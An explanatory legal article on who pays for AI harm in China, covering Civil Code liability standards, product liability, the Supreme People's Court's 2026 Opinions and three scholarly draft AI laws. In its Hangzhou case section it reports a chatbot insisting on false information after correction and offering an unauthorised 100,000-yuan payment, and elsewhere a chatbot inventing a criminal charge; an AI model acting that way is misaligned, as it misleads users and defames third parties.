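# Liability for AI harm under China's proposed AI law: fault, presumed fault or strict liability

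## How Chinese tort law decides who pays and who must prove it

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system in China injures someone, damages property or produces a harmful falsehood, tort law decides whether anybody has to pay. Tort law covers compensation for harm outside contracts, and China's tort rules are mainly in Book Seven of the Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2021. Book Seven has chapters on defective products, traffic accidents, medical malpractice and domesticated animals, but none on AI. Chinese legal scholars disagree about which rule should apply to AI. Some would make the injured person prove that an AI company was careless, some would make the company prove that it was careful, and some would make the company pay even if it was careful.

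China has no national AI law, but the government is working on one, which makes the argument over liability matter more now. Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), told a press conference on 3 November 2026 that work on a basic, comprehensive AI law would speed up, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) had reported much the same promise from the commission on 31 July. Neither report gives a date for the law.

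China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), appears to be in less of a hurry to pass an AI law. Its Standing Committee (NPCSC) passes most laws between the annual full sessions. The committee's legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for further reading and 19 for a first reading, and none is an AI law. The plan puts AI in a third tier of preparatory projects, which the responsible bodies are to research and draft and the committee will review as circumstances allow. *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, from the legal guide Legal 500, notes that the government has published no official draft.

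Scholars wrote the best-known drafts. A group including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law wrote the CUPL draft of March 2024, and a team led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the CASS model law, first issued in August 2023 and revised since. A third proposal, from Zhejiang University, appeared in October 2026. None of the three is legally binding.

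### Three standards in the Civil Code

The default is fault liability: the defendant pays only if the injured person proves that it acted intentionally or negligently. Article 1165, paragraph 1, of the NPC's *中华人民共和国民法典* (2020), the Chinese text of the Code, makes a person liable who through fault infringes another's civil rights and interests and causes damage. (The English translation on a China Daily site drops the words about damage. The Chinese text has them, and it prevails.)

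*《民法典》第1165条第1款(过错责任一般规定)评注*, a scholarly commentary on this paragraph, breaks it down into compensable harm, faulty conduct and causation. On its reading, courts can judge fault by a single standard, the conduct of a reasonable person, without distinguishing intention from negligence. The foreseeability test for fault is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen some unreasonable harm, while the test for causation is whether such a person would have foreseen the kind of harm that actually happened. The causation test could well be harder to apply to a system whose makers cannot list its possible outputs in advance.

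Under the Civil Procedure Law, each party must supply evidence for its own claims, so the injured person must prove harm, causation and fault. This duty is called the burden of proof, and the party that bears it loses if the fact remains uncertain.

Article 1165, paragraph 2, sets out presumed fault, under which the law assumes that the defendant was at fault and makes it pay unless it proves otherwise. The Code's rules on schools show how this presumption can decide a case. If a child under eight is hurt at school, Article 1199 makes the school liable unless it proves that it fulfilled its duties of education and management. If the child is eight or older, Article 1200 makes the school liable only if it failed in those duties, and the family has to prove the failure. The school's duties are the same in both cases, but the child's age determines who loses if nobody can find out what the teachers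 did.

A patient suing a hospital normally has to prove fault (Article 1218), but the Code presumes it if the hospital has broken the rules on diagnosis and treatment, hidden or refused to hand over the medical records, or lost, forged or illegally destroyed them (Article 1222). The Code also presumes fault against zoos whose animals hurt someone (Article 1248), those in charge of buildings from which parts fall (Article 1253) and those responsible for trees that fall on people (Article 1257).

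Strict liability, which Chinese texts call no-fault liability, rests on Article 1166, under which courts hold someone liable regardless of fault where a law provides for it. It applies to polluters and to the operators of aircraft and high-speed trains. An aircraft operator is not liable if it proves that the victim caused the damage intentionally (Article 1238), and a high-speed rail operator is not liable if it proves either that or force majeure (Article 1240). Neither can avoid liability by proving that it operated carefully.

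In the table, the claimant is the injured person. Product liability has its own row because it is a form of strict liability that also requires a defect.

| Standard | Harm | Causation | Fault | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability (Art. 1165, para. 1) | Claimant proves | Claimant proves | Claimant proves | Not needed |
| Presumed fault (Art. 1165, para. 2) | Claimant proves | Claimant proves | Defendant must disprove | Not needed |
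| Strict liability (Art. 1166) | Claimant proves | Claimant proves, unless a statute reverses this | Irrelevant | Not needed |
| Product liability (Art. 1202) | Claimant proves | Claimant proves | Irrelevant | Claimant proves |

Pollution is the case where a statute reverses the burden of proving causation. Article 1230 requires the polluter to prove that its conduct did not cause the damage, which goes much further than strict liability alone.

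Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, and nobody can establish whether the company running it had tested it properly. Under fault liability the pedestrian loses, because she has to prove that the company was at fault. Presumed fault shifts that burden to the company, so she wins on the same evidence. Under strict liability the testing doesn't matter, and she only has to show that the robot hit her and what the injury cost. If she sues the robot's producer for a defective product, the testing again doesn't matter directly, but she has to show that the robot was defective.

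### Why the choice belongs to the legislature

Presumed fault and strict liability both depend on a phrase in the Code, 法律规定 ("provisions of law"). Article 1165, paragraph 2, applies only where a law presumes fault, and Article 1166 only where a law imposes liability without fault. Neither article creates such a case by itself. A judge who thinks an AI company should have to prove it was careful can therefore require this only if a statute already covers the situation. Otherwise, ordinary fault applies. China's Legislation Law supports this reading, since it reserves the basic civil system to statutes. The Supreme People's Court's guidance to judges, such as its Opinions of 7 September 2026 on disputes involving AI, does not count as a statute.

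This limit still leaves some help for a claimant who formally bears the burden of proof. Judges can infer carelessness from the circumstances. Under the Supreme People's Court's evidence rules, they can also accept one party's account of a document if the other party controls it and refuses, without good reason, to produce it.

The strict rules also include one fairly open clause, Article 1236, which makes anyone who engages in ultra-hazardous operations liable for the damage but doesn't list the operations. A court could in principle try to apply it to some AI systems, but that would be a stretch because the examples in the rest of the chapter are all physical dangers: nuclear facilities, aircraft, explosives, poisons, high voltage, underground digging and fast trains.

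A new AI law could presume fault for a class of AI providers or make them strictly liable, and the Civil Code would give that rule effect. The legislature could set different standards for different cases. It could tie a presumption of fault to missing records, as the Code does for hospitals, or require defendants to disprove causation, as the Code does for polluters. It could also cap compensation, following Article 1244, which upholds statutory limits on compensation for ultra-hazardous activities unless the defendant acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

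The legislature has already used this power once in a neighbouring field, in Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. If an organisation or individual handling personal information infringes a person's rights in that information and causes damage, the handler must pay unless it can prove that it was not at fault. The person still has to prove the infringement, the damage and the link between them. Compensation is based on the person's loss or the handler's gain, and where both are hard to determine, the court sets a sum according to the circumstances.

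Article 69 applies to AI companies whenever they handle personal information. For instance, the Beijing Internet Court has held that facial information in face-swapping apps is personal information under that law, according to Legal 500. So presumed fault is already the rule for one kind of AI harm. Article 69 doesn't help someone who loses money because a chatbot gave wrong advice, since the wrong doesn't involve how the company handled personal data.

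### Product liability and the defect the claimant must show

For physical injuries, the most promising route to strict liability is China's existing law on defective products. Under Article 1202 of the Civil Code, a producer must pay when a defect in its product causes damage to another person. The claimant doesn't have to show that the producer was careless, but she must meet several other requirements.

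Product liability applies only if there is a product, which the NPC's *中华人民共和国产品质量法* (2018), the current Product Quality Law, defines as something processed or manufactured for sale. A car or a robot clearly qualifies, along with the software inside it. A chatbot on a website is much more doubtful, and the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service in China's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination" (a confident but false output). *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, a Chinese article on reforming AI product liability, argues that a product need not be tangible, that even the information an AI system produces could count as one, and that the line between products and services has to be drawn type by type.

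Next comes the defect. Article 46 of the National People's Congress' *Product Quality Law of the People's Republic of China* (2000) defines it as an unreasonable danger to people's safety or to other people's property. Where a national or industry safety standard exists for the product, failure to meet that standard is a defect too. (The legislature has amended the law twice since 2000 without changing its rules on defects and the producer's defences.)

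Whether a product is defective can depend on whether its danger is "unreasonable", as two lawsuits over automatic emergency braking in cars show (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026, *Product Liability and Safety*). In one, the court found an electric car defective. In the other, the Intermediate People's Court of Taizhou, in Jiangsu province, found that the braking system could not detect certain targets in some situations. The user manual had clearly told buyers this. The court concluded that a technical limit the buyer knew about was not an unreasonable danger, and that the car was not defective.

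The Taizhou claimant sued under a strict standard and still lost, and the producer did not have to prove that it had been careful. In practice, the test for a defect raises some of the same questions as a fault case: what the producer knew about the system's limits, what it told people, and what a buyer could fairly expect. For an AI system these questions are technical, and the company will have most of the evidence. A claimant can show fairly easily that a car failed to brake, but to show that a reasonably safe car would have braked, she may need an expert and access to the system's data.

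She must then show that the defect caused damage covered by Article 41 of the Product Quality Law, which means injury to people or damage to property other than the defective product itself. This fits a collision well, but it fits a false statement about someone's character poorly, and probably bad investment advice too, because neither looks much like a danger to the safety of persons or property.

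Article 1203 of the Civil Code lets an injured person claim compensation from either the producer or the seller. The producer ultimately bears the loss if it caused the defect, and the seller does if the seller's fault caused the defect. If a third party such as a carrier or a warehouse was to blame, the producer or seller pays first and then recovers the money from that party (Article 1204). The Code doesn't settle who counts as the producer when one company trains a model and another builds it into a device.

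Once the claimant has shown all this, the burden moves. Under Article 41 of the Product Quality Law the producer escapes if it proves any one of three things:

- it had not put the product into circulation;
- the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation;
- the science and technology of that time could not have detected the defect.

Lawyers usually call the last of these the development-risk defence. Under the article's wording, the standard is the general state of science and technology, so a producer can't rely on its own ignorance if others in the field could have found the problem. The rule is awkward for AI because developers regularly discover behaviour after release that no earlier test had found, and a producer could argue that nobody's tests would have found it.

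The second defence raises another problem because it assumes that a product is finished when it leaves the factory, whereas many AI systems receive updates for years and some go on learning from use. If an update introduces a fault eighteen months after the sale, a producer would say that the fault did not exist when the product went into circulation. A claimant might answer that each update puts a new version into circulation. The article does not settle the question.

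*人工智能产品责任的立法更新* proposes changes to both defences. Courts would take updates and self-learning into account when a producer argues that a defect arose after release. The law would narrow the development-risk defence, for example by treating AI systems differently according to their risk and requiring producers to monitor them after release. The article also proposes a presumption of causation in suitable cases, which would leave claimants with one less thing to prove, but it describes a separate defence for open-source developers as unnecessary.

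Existing law already imposes part of that duty to keep watch. Under Article 1206 of the Civil Code, a producer or seller who discovers a defect after release must act in time, by stopping sales, issuing warnings or recalling the product. One that acts late or ineffectively is liable for the additional harm that results, so a producer can still owe damages for a defect that no one could have detected at launch. Article 1207 also allows punitive damages if a producer or seller knowingly sells a defective product, or fails to take effective remedial measures, and someone dies or is seriously injured. Article 1205 lets people endangered by a defect demand that the producer or seller remove the danger before anyone is hurt.

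Only the legislature could change the three defences themselves, and it could do so in either the Product Quality Law or the AI law. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) released a revised Product Quality Law for public comment in October 2023, in its *关于征求《中华人民共和国产品质量法（公开征求意见稿）》意见的通知* (2023). *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* recommends that this revision and the AI law start together so that their rules on safety and liability fit. But the NPCSC plan for 2026 doesn't list the Product Quality Law, even among the preparatory projects. If the AI law comes first, its drafters will have to decide whether to write their own rules on defects and defences or leave AI producers under the existing ones.

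## How courts apply these rules to AI today

Chinese courts must decide AI cases under existing statutes. To make those decisions more consistent, the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions on disputes involving AI, the *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), which took effect on the day of issue, 7 September 2026. Articles 3 to 11 of the 24 articles deal with liability for harm.

Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* describes the Opinions as a policy document that guides courts in applying existing statutes and carries significant practical authority. The court could have issued a judicial interpretation, which is more formal, but a policy document better suited a fast-changing subject. The court intends judicial interpretations to last and tends to draft them slowly, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s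 Congress* (2026). The drafters consulted local courts, government departments, industry and selected scholars, but not the general public.

When the court published the document, it explained that judges should make full use of existing laws until there is an AI law. People's Daily's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) adds the economic reason that heavy liability at an early stage of the industry could discourage innovation. Members of the court's judicial committee, which reviewed the draft, also wanted judges to restrain AI companies' drive for profit and said that companies could not take the profits without the liability, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

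### Fault as the default

Under Article 3 of the Opinions, courts apply ordinary fault liability to AI unless a statute clearly provides for presumed fault or strict liability. This mostly restates the Civil Code, but in practice it probably stops judges from treating AI as a special danger that justifies a stricter rule. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, interprets Article 3 in the commentary *规则转译* (2026) as a rejection of applying strict liability too readily.

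Article 3 also lists what judges should weigh when they decide whether someone was at fault, and how seriously:

- for the AI application, its setting, its degree of autonomy, the transparency of the technology and information, its potential risks and how widely they could spread;
- for developers and providers, the steps they took to prevent or reduce harm, and what was technically possible;
- for users, how far they could foresee and control the harm.

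Article 2 tells courts to take account of differences between general-purpose and specialised models, and between open and closed ones, when they divide responsibility.

The list does not weight its factors, and some can favor either side. A highly autonomous system leaves its user with less control, which suggests that the provider should take more care. But the provider can argue that autonomy also made the output harder to foresee. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, welcomes the Opinions in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) but finds the test for fault still hard to apply. Sun expects courts to demand more care from providers for riskier uses, such as medical and financial AI, without changing the standard.

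Article 6 affects the Personal Information Protection Law's presumption of fault, the only such presumption that already covers many AI companies. A developer that trains a model on lawfully public personal information, within a reasonable scope, generally does not infringe a person's rights unless that person has clearly refused. The law still requires consent where the processing has a major effect on the person. The presumption helps only people who have first shown an infringement, so it will do little for most people whose public posts end up in training data.

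Other articles define specific wrongs. Under Article 4, for example, someone who uses AI to make and publish a recognisable likeness of a person without consent generally infringes that person's rights. Article 5 covers people who use AI to uncover private information. These rules make a wrongful act easier to establish, but mainly against the person who misused the AI.

### The Hangzhou "hallucination" case

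The Hangzhou Internet Court had already worked out much of this approach in a judgment that Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, dates to January 2026. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) describes the court's reasoning in some detail.

On 29 June 2025 a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and the chatbot gave inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. When the user corrected it, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if its content was wrong. The user then supplied admissions information from the university's own website, and the chatbot replied that it had been wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the chatbot.

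The court first held that the "promise" did not bind the company. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as anyone's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to express an intention to pay, and nothing showed that it had agreed to be bound by the chatbot's output. Social convention and commercial practice also gave the user no good reason to rely on a randomly generated offer.

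The court then had to choose between product liability and fault. It classified the chatbot as a service, as the government's 2023 interim measures on generative AI do, and applied fault liability. It gave four further reasons:

- the service had no specific, fixed purpose and no workable standard for quality inspection;
- the information it generated was not normally highly dangerous in the Civil Code's sense;
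- the provider could not sufficiently foresee or control the content;
- strict liability might burden providers unduly and hold back the industry.

The first of these fits a general chatbot much better than, say, a program that only reads X-rays, which has a specific purpose and can be tested against known results. The last is a policy argument that would apply to almost any young technology.

The user complained of a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking facts and suing. These losses were purely economic, with no injury to the user's person, property or reputation, and could not by themselves make the company's conduct wrongful. The court therefore asked whether the company had breached a duty of care, and it set out three duties. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must prominently warn users that the output may be inaccurate, and warn them immediately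 in certain situations where major interests are at stake. It must also take the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable.

The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. The court found that these measures amounted to reasonable care.

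The user also failed to prove the remaining elements. There was no valid evidence of actual loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially influenced the decision about where to apply. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

The result would probably have been the same under any of the standards Chinese scholars are debating. The court was satisfied that the company had been careful, so presumed fault would not have helped the user. Strict liability would not have helped either, because the user proved neither harm nor causation. The case is therefore important for what the court said about services and duties of care, but it is weak evidence of how much the choice of standard matters to claimants.

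### When the provider has to pay

Chinese providers do not always win. People's Court Daily mentions the Hangzhou judgment alongside another well-known "hallucination" case, in which a court held the provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge. The newspaper does not identify the court or give its reasons, so any explanation of why the results differed is partly inference.

The most likely explanation is the kind of harm involved. A false statement that someone committed a crime harms that person's reputation, which the Civil Code protects as a right in itself. The Hangzhou court distinguished harm to such rights from the purely economic loss in its case. Loss is also easier to see when other people can read a false accusation than when a user notices an error about a campus and checks the university's website.

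The warnings probably matter less as well. A notice that answers may be wrong alerts the user, but it does nothing for a third person whom the answer accuses of a crime. Commenting on the Hangzhou judgment in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, Tsinghua University law professor Cheng Xiao takes the view that a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates content that the law expressly prohibits, but only has to make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy. If a court treats an invented criminal accusation as prohibited content, the provider faces a standard close to strict liability, although the court still calls it fault.

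Article 7 of the Opinions now gives courts a more cautious rule for such cases. If generative AI produces content that violates someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights, that person can notify the provider. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the person's real identity. After receiving it, the provider is liable for the damage if it doesn't promptly take measures such as stopping the system from generating the content. If a user deliberately prompted the system to produce the content, the user is liable too.

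The drafters borrowed this notice rule from the Civil Code, which requires internet platforms to take down unlawful posts after notice. Sun points out that a platform stores a post at an address, but a chatbot generates its statement afresh each time, so there may be no link to report and nothing to delete. A valid notice therefore does not need a web address, and the provider may have to block the prompts that lead to the statement. The notice also makes fault easier for the claimant to prove, because she can show when the provider learned of the problem and what it did next.

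A provider may be liable even if it has not received a notice. Under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, a platform that knows or should know that a user is violating someone's rights, and does nothing, is jointly liable with that user. The Opinions have no separate article on this, but the judicial committee said courts might apply Article 1197 to AI companies that ignore obvious violations.

Victims of a deepfake or similar abuse can also ask for an injunction before the damage spreads. Under Article 8, they need evidence of a violation that would cause hard-to-repair harm, according to China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). The court can order the user to stop and the AI provider to take measures.

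Copyright owners have won under fault rules as well. Liang reports that in cases about the Japanese superhero Ultraman, courts held AI platforms liable because users could upload Ultraman images and train models that generated lookalikes. The courts expected more care from platforms that had more control and profited more.

### Evidence and open-source software

Fault is hard to prove when the company holds the records. The Opinions address this problem most directly in copyright cases. The copyright owner must first produce evidence of facts such as that the AI generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the original work. A developer that denies infringement must then prove where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model operates. According to China Youth Daily, Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, justified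 this on the grounds that AI is complex and opaque and that outsiders cannot get the evidence.

The same reasoning would seem to apply to a pedestrian hit by a robot or a person defamed by a chatbot, but the rule is for copyright cases. Under more general rules, other claimants can ask the court to collect or preserve evidence they cannot obtain themselves. Sun explains that the rule against parties that withhold documents covers electronic data too. Article 17 also requires judges to guide the parties on what they need to prove and to draw on experts and technical investigators when needed.

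None of this shifts the burden of proof on fault, so the claimant still loses if the company produces its logs and they are inconclusive. She may also get little help if the company never kept the relevant logs.

Developers of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, get some protection. Courts should consider the type of licence, the developer's safety measures and how much it disclosed. A developer that provides a code module for free and has publicly explained its functions and security risks may escape liability altogether, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). Shen Weixing, head of Tsinghua University's Institute for Intelligent Rule of Law, defends the exemption in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster. He says such developers charge nothing and cannot control what others later do with the code.

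The exemption appears in the intellectual property part of the Opinions, so it is doubtful whether it applies in a personal injury case. Fang also considers its limits unclear.

### Self-driving cars and other physical products

For AI in physical form, the courts start from product liability. Sun distinguishes it from generative AI by how harm happens, because a self-driving car acts directly on people and property, whereas generative AI mainly produces information. To decide whether an AI product is defective, courts should consider its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it. Listing self-learning as a factor doesn't settle whether the producer is liable for harm caused by what a product learns after sale.

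The line between products and services is hard to apply in some cases. A household robot might run on the same language model as a chatbot and give the same dangerous advice about mixing household cleaners. The robot is clearly a product, while the chatbot is a service under the Hangzhou court's reasoning. Under Sun's distinction, a court could perhaps apply fault liability to the robot's advice and product liability to its movements, but the Opinions do not require this approach.

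Most disputes so far concern driver assistance, where a person is still supposed to drive. If a defect in the car and the driver's fault combine to cause the same damage, the victim can claim against the driver and the producer or seller together, according to 央视新闻's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026). The Supreme People's Court based this on Article 1172 of the Civil Code, under which each party pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the shares are hard to determine.

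Suppose a car fails to brake for a stopped lorry while its driver is looking at a phone, and a passenger suffers 1 million yuan in losses. If the court puts 60% of the responsibility on the driver and 40% on the producer, the driver owes the passenger 600,000 yuan and the producer owes 400,000. If the court can't work out the shares, each owes 500,000. But the equal split only helps once the passenger has proved the car was defective.

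Drivers are likely to bear a large share of these losses. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guiding cases on criminal liability, under which drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after they switch on driver assistance. The Taizhou court's ruling that a clearly disclosed limit was not a defect also favours producers.

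Under the Opinions, however, consumers can claim compensation if a producer or seller harms them by making false or misleading statements about a car's level of automation or performance. A producer that describes a limit in the manual but advertises the car as driving itself therefore risks liability. This rule protects consumers, so a pedestrian hit by the car would normally need another basis for a claim.

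Fully self-driving cars raise a different problem because they may have no driver to share the loss. Under Article 76 of the current Road Traffic Safety Law, the "motor vehicle side" generally pays for losses beyond the compulsory insurance when a car hits a pedestrian who was not at fault. Without a driver, the "motor vehicle side" could be the owner, the company operating the car or conceivably its manufacturer.

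The legislature is now revising that law. On 25 August 2026, the government submitted to the NPCSC a draft that would establish a road safety regime for self-driving cars, according to People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026). It is unclear how far the draft would change who pays after a crash. Safety duties alone could affect lawsuits, since a company that broke them would find it harder to argue that it had been careful. A revised statute could also name the party that must pay and, unlike the Opinions, hold it to a stricter standard.

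## What the scholars' drafts would change

Chinese courts apply fault liability to AI harm by default, and will do so until a statute changes the rule. Chinese scholars have proposed three replacements, none of them binding. Each would list duties for AI companies and link compensation to breaches of those duties. The drafts differ mainly in when the company, rather than the injured person, bears the burden of proof. None would make AI providers strictly liable in all cases.

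### The CASS model law

DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation of the first version of the CASS model law. Under Article 66, a developer or provider would be liable if it had failed to fulfil its obligations under the law and its AI infringed someone's personal rights and interests and caused damage. It could still avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault.

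Those obligations would require developers and providers to test a system's security before release, manage its risks throughout its life and keep the risk records for at least three years. Providers would also have to keep automatic logs and carry out an audit every two years. Products on a "Negative List" of riskier AI would need a permit, and their providers would have to ensure that a human could take over at any time. The list affects which duties a company has, but Article 66 applies the same liability standard to every company.

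Article 66 does not settle who must prove the breach. If the ordinary rule of procedure applies, the injured person must show which duty the company broke before the presumption of fault helps her. The presumption would then add little, because a company that skipped a compulsory safety test will rarely have a good excuse. On the other reading, the company would have to prove that it had complied, as part of disproving fault. The wording fits the first reading better, because the breach is one of the conditions of liability and only the absence of fault comes after "unless".

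The clause closely resembles Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, including its formula for compensation. But Article 69 does not separately require a breach of duty, so on the first reading, Article 66 would help claimants less than Article 69 does. The English phrase "personal rights and interests" also leaves unclear whether someone who lost only money could use the clause.

The team has revised the model law several times since. Version 2.0 was out by 2024, when Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) discussed what an AI law should contain in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*. Version 3.0 followed in 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a summary by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, mentions a new "safe harbor" for generative AI liability, aimed particularly at cases where causation is uncertain or many parties contributed to the result. A safe harbour protects a company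 from liability if it meets certain conditions, which the summary does not list. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes an updated proposal that would enhance the safe harbour for generative AI providers. That fits version 3.0 and may mean that an earlier version already had such a rule.

If the safe harbour works like the notice rule in the 2026 Opinions, it would matter a great deal for defamation and deepfakes but very little for physical injuries. The model law is now at version 4.0, but the wording of the liability clauses in versions 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 was not available for comparison, so the points about Article 66 cover only version 1.0.

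### The CUPL draft: ordinary and critical AI

The CUPL draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2024), divides AI into two classes and gives each its own liability rule.

Article 85 would make a provider of ordinary AI liable if its product or service caused damage and the provider had not met its obligations under the law. The article does not shift the burden of proof, so the injured person would presumably have to prove the breach. This is close to fault liability, except that the injured person could point to a specific duty instead of arguing about what a reasonable company would have done.

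How much that helps depends on the duty. The general duty to prevent safety incidents is vague, because the precautions only have to suit the size and probability of the risk, the state of the technology and the cost. Proving a breach of that duty would be about as hard as proving carelessness. Other duties leave a paper trail. A provider must assess the risks before launch, keep the assessment for at least three years, save its logs and tell users about the system's limitations. If the assessment doesn't exist, the claimant has her breach. (A company that launched a service four years before an accident could lawfully have thrown the original assessment away, though it would need a new one after any significant change.)

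For critical AI, Article 85 presumes that the provider was at fault and leaves it to prove otherwise. Article 50 defines critical AI as:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights and interests such as life, freedom and dignity;
- foundation models (large general models on which other companies build) above a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use;
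- other cases that laws and administrative regulations specify.

The second category includes diagnostic programs because they can harm patients. The third covers foundation models because of their size, though the draft doesn't set the thresholds. The presumption could therefore apply to a trivial error by a large chatbot but not to a serious one by a small program that no one had classified as critical.

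It is also unclear when a system becomes critical. Under Article 62 the authorities identify critical AI and announce the results, and under Article 53 the provider must register within seven working days of being notified. A company that had not been notified would probably argue that the presumption did not yet apply to it. An injured person would answer that Article 50 defines critical AI by its impact and doesn't mention notice. This could decide a case involving a new product, because an accident may well happen before the authorities have looked at the product.

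The same paragraph of Article 85 applies any limit on compensation set by another law, unless the developer or provider acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The draft itself sets no limit.

### Users, products, foundation models and insurance

Article 86 of the CUPL draft covers harm that arises when someone uses AI. A user who is at fault is liable, and a developer or provider that has failed in its duties bears "corresponding" liability. This is the main way to hold a developer liable, since Article 85 covers only providers. But the two articles overlap. If a hospital uses a critical diagnostic system and a patient is harmed, Article 85 presumes that the provider was at fault, whereas Article 86 seems to require proof that the provider failed in its duties. Article 85 should probably prevail because it is the more specific rule for critical AI, but the draft doesn't settle the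 point.

Article 87 sets a notice rule for cases where users commit wrongs with an AI service, much like the one in the 2026 Opinions. A provider that receives a notice must pass it on to the user and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing the account. If it acts too slowly, it becomes jointly and severally liable with the user for the additional damage, so the victim can collect that whole amount from either. A provider that knew or should have known about the wrong and did nothing shares liability for all the damage.

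The rule in the Opinions also covers content that no user meant to produce. If a chatbot invented a criminal conviction for someone in answer to an innocent question, the CUPL draft's notice rule would not apply, and that person would have to rely on Article 85.

Under Article 88, a person injured by a defective AI product could claim compensation from the producer and the seller. If the AI provider is also the producer or seller, she could choose between product liability and the AI law's own rules. She would choose product liability if she could prove a defect, because it would not matter how careful the company had been. If she could not prove one and the company provided critical AI, she would rely on the presumption of fault. The draft refers to "products and services" throughout without defining either, so software companies could keep arguing that they sell services rather than products.

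Article 89 would allow punitive damages more widely than the Civil Code's product rules do. It would also cover AI services, and it would not require death or serious injury. Punitive damages would be available if the wrongdoer knew of a significant safety risk and failed to take the necessary measures, and the circumstances were serious. The article does not specify the amount.

When a company builds a service on someone else's foundation model and breaks the law, Article 90 makes those who develop, provide or use the service liable. The foundation model's provider shares liability only if it knew or should have known about illegal activities and failed to act. Providers of open-source foundation models are exempt from even this liability. Someone harmed by an unintentional error in a small company's product would therefore struggle to claim against the large company whose model it uses.

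Insurance is voluntary under the draft. If a provider or user has it, Article 91 lets the injured person claim directly from the insurer, and the wrongdoer covers any shortfall. The article doesn't expressly require the insured company to be liable first, but liability insurance normally does, so a court might well read that condition into the article.

Article 93 of the draft would reduce administrative and criminal penalties for companies that run an effective compliance system and cooperate with the authorities, but they would still owe compensation. Article 66 separately offers "liability relief" to companies in regulatory pilot schemes, without making clear whether this includes claims by injured people. Article 95 excludes free and open-source AI from the whole law, so the draft's duties and its presumption of fault would not apply, though the Civil Code still would. A company that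 charges for a service built on an open-source model would presumably still be covered by the law.

### The Zhejiang University draft

Zhejiang University released version 1.0 of its 99-article draft on 24 September 2026. This account of its liability rules relies on Cover News's *AI造成损害找不到责任方？* (2026), not the draft itself. The draft distinguishes developers, providers, users and deployers (broadly, organisations that put a system to use, such as a hospital). Each party's duties depend on how much control it actually has over the system.

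This draft would change the basic standard less than the other two would. Anyone who breaches the draft's duties and causes damage would be liable under the Civil Code, and product liability would apply to defective systems. Users who fail to take the care their professional knowledge calls for would bear responsibility themselves, unless the system was defective. A doctor would also have to review and sign an AI-generated diagnosis before it entered the medical record, which would make it harder for a hospital to blame the software.

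The draft would shift the burden of proof only in particular situations. If someone produces evidence that an AI system discriminated against her, the company holding the system's records would have to prove that it had a legitimate reason for treating her differently and had taken measures against discrimination. A person seriously affected by an automated decision could also demand an explanation, and if the company refused without good reason, the court could presume fault. The Civil Code treats hospitals that withhold medical records similarly.

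The draft's biggest change would be to who pays when victims cannot recover their losses through a lawsuit. Providers and deployers of high-impact AI would have to buy liability insurance, and the authorities could suspend those that did not. A national relief fund would compensate victims when the responsible party was unknown, could not pay or had not paid enough. China already has compulsory insurance and a relief fund for road accidents. The AI fund looks considerably broader than the road accident fund, which advances rescue costs in limited situations, such as hit-and-run accidents, and can recover the money from whoever was responsible.

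The draft presumes that tasks affecting life and health are high-impact. Unlike the CUPL draft in its treatment of foundation models, it rules out using model size or computing power alone to decide legal liability or whether a system is high-impact. Providers of foundation models could be jointly liable for harm. Open-source providers would in principle be exempt if they had documented the model and warned of its risks, unless they deliberately hid a major defect or took a substantial part in an illegal use.

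Companies would have to assess whether a system's abilities and reliability suit the task it is given. A court could not treat that assessment as sufficient proof of fault, causation or liability, so its result would not automatically clear the company or make it liable. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's Institute of Digital Rule of Law, told Red Star News that the link between these assessments and existing tort rules still needed work (*浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*, 2026).

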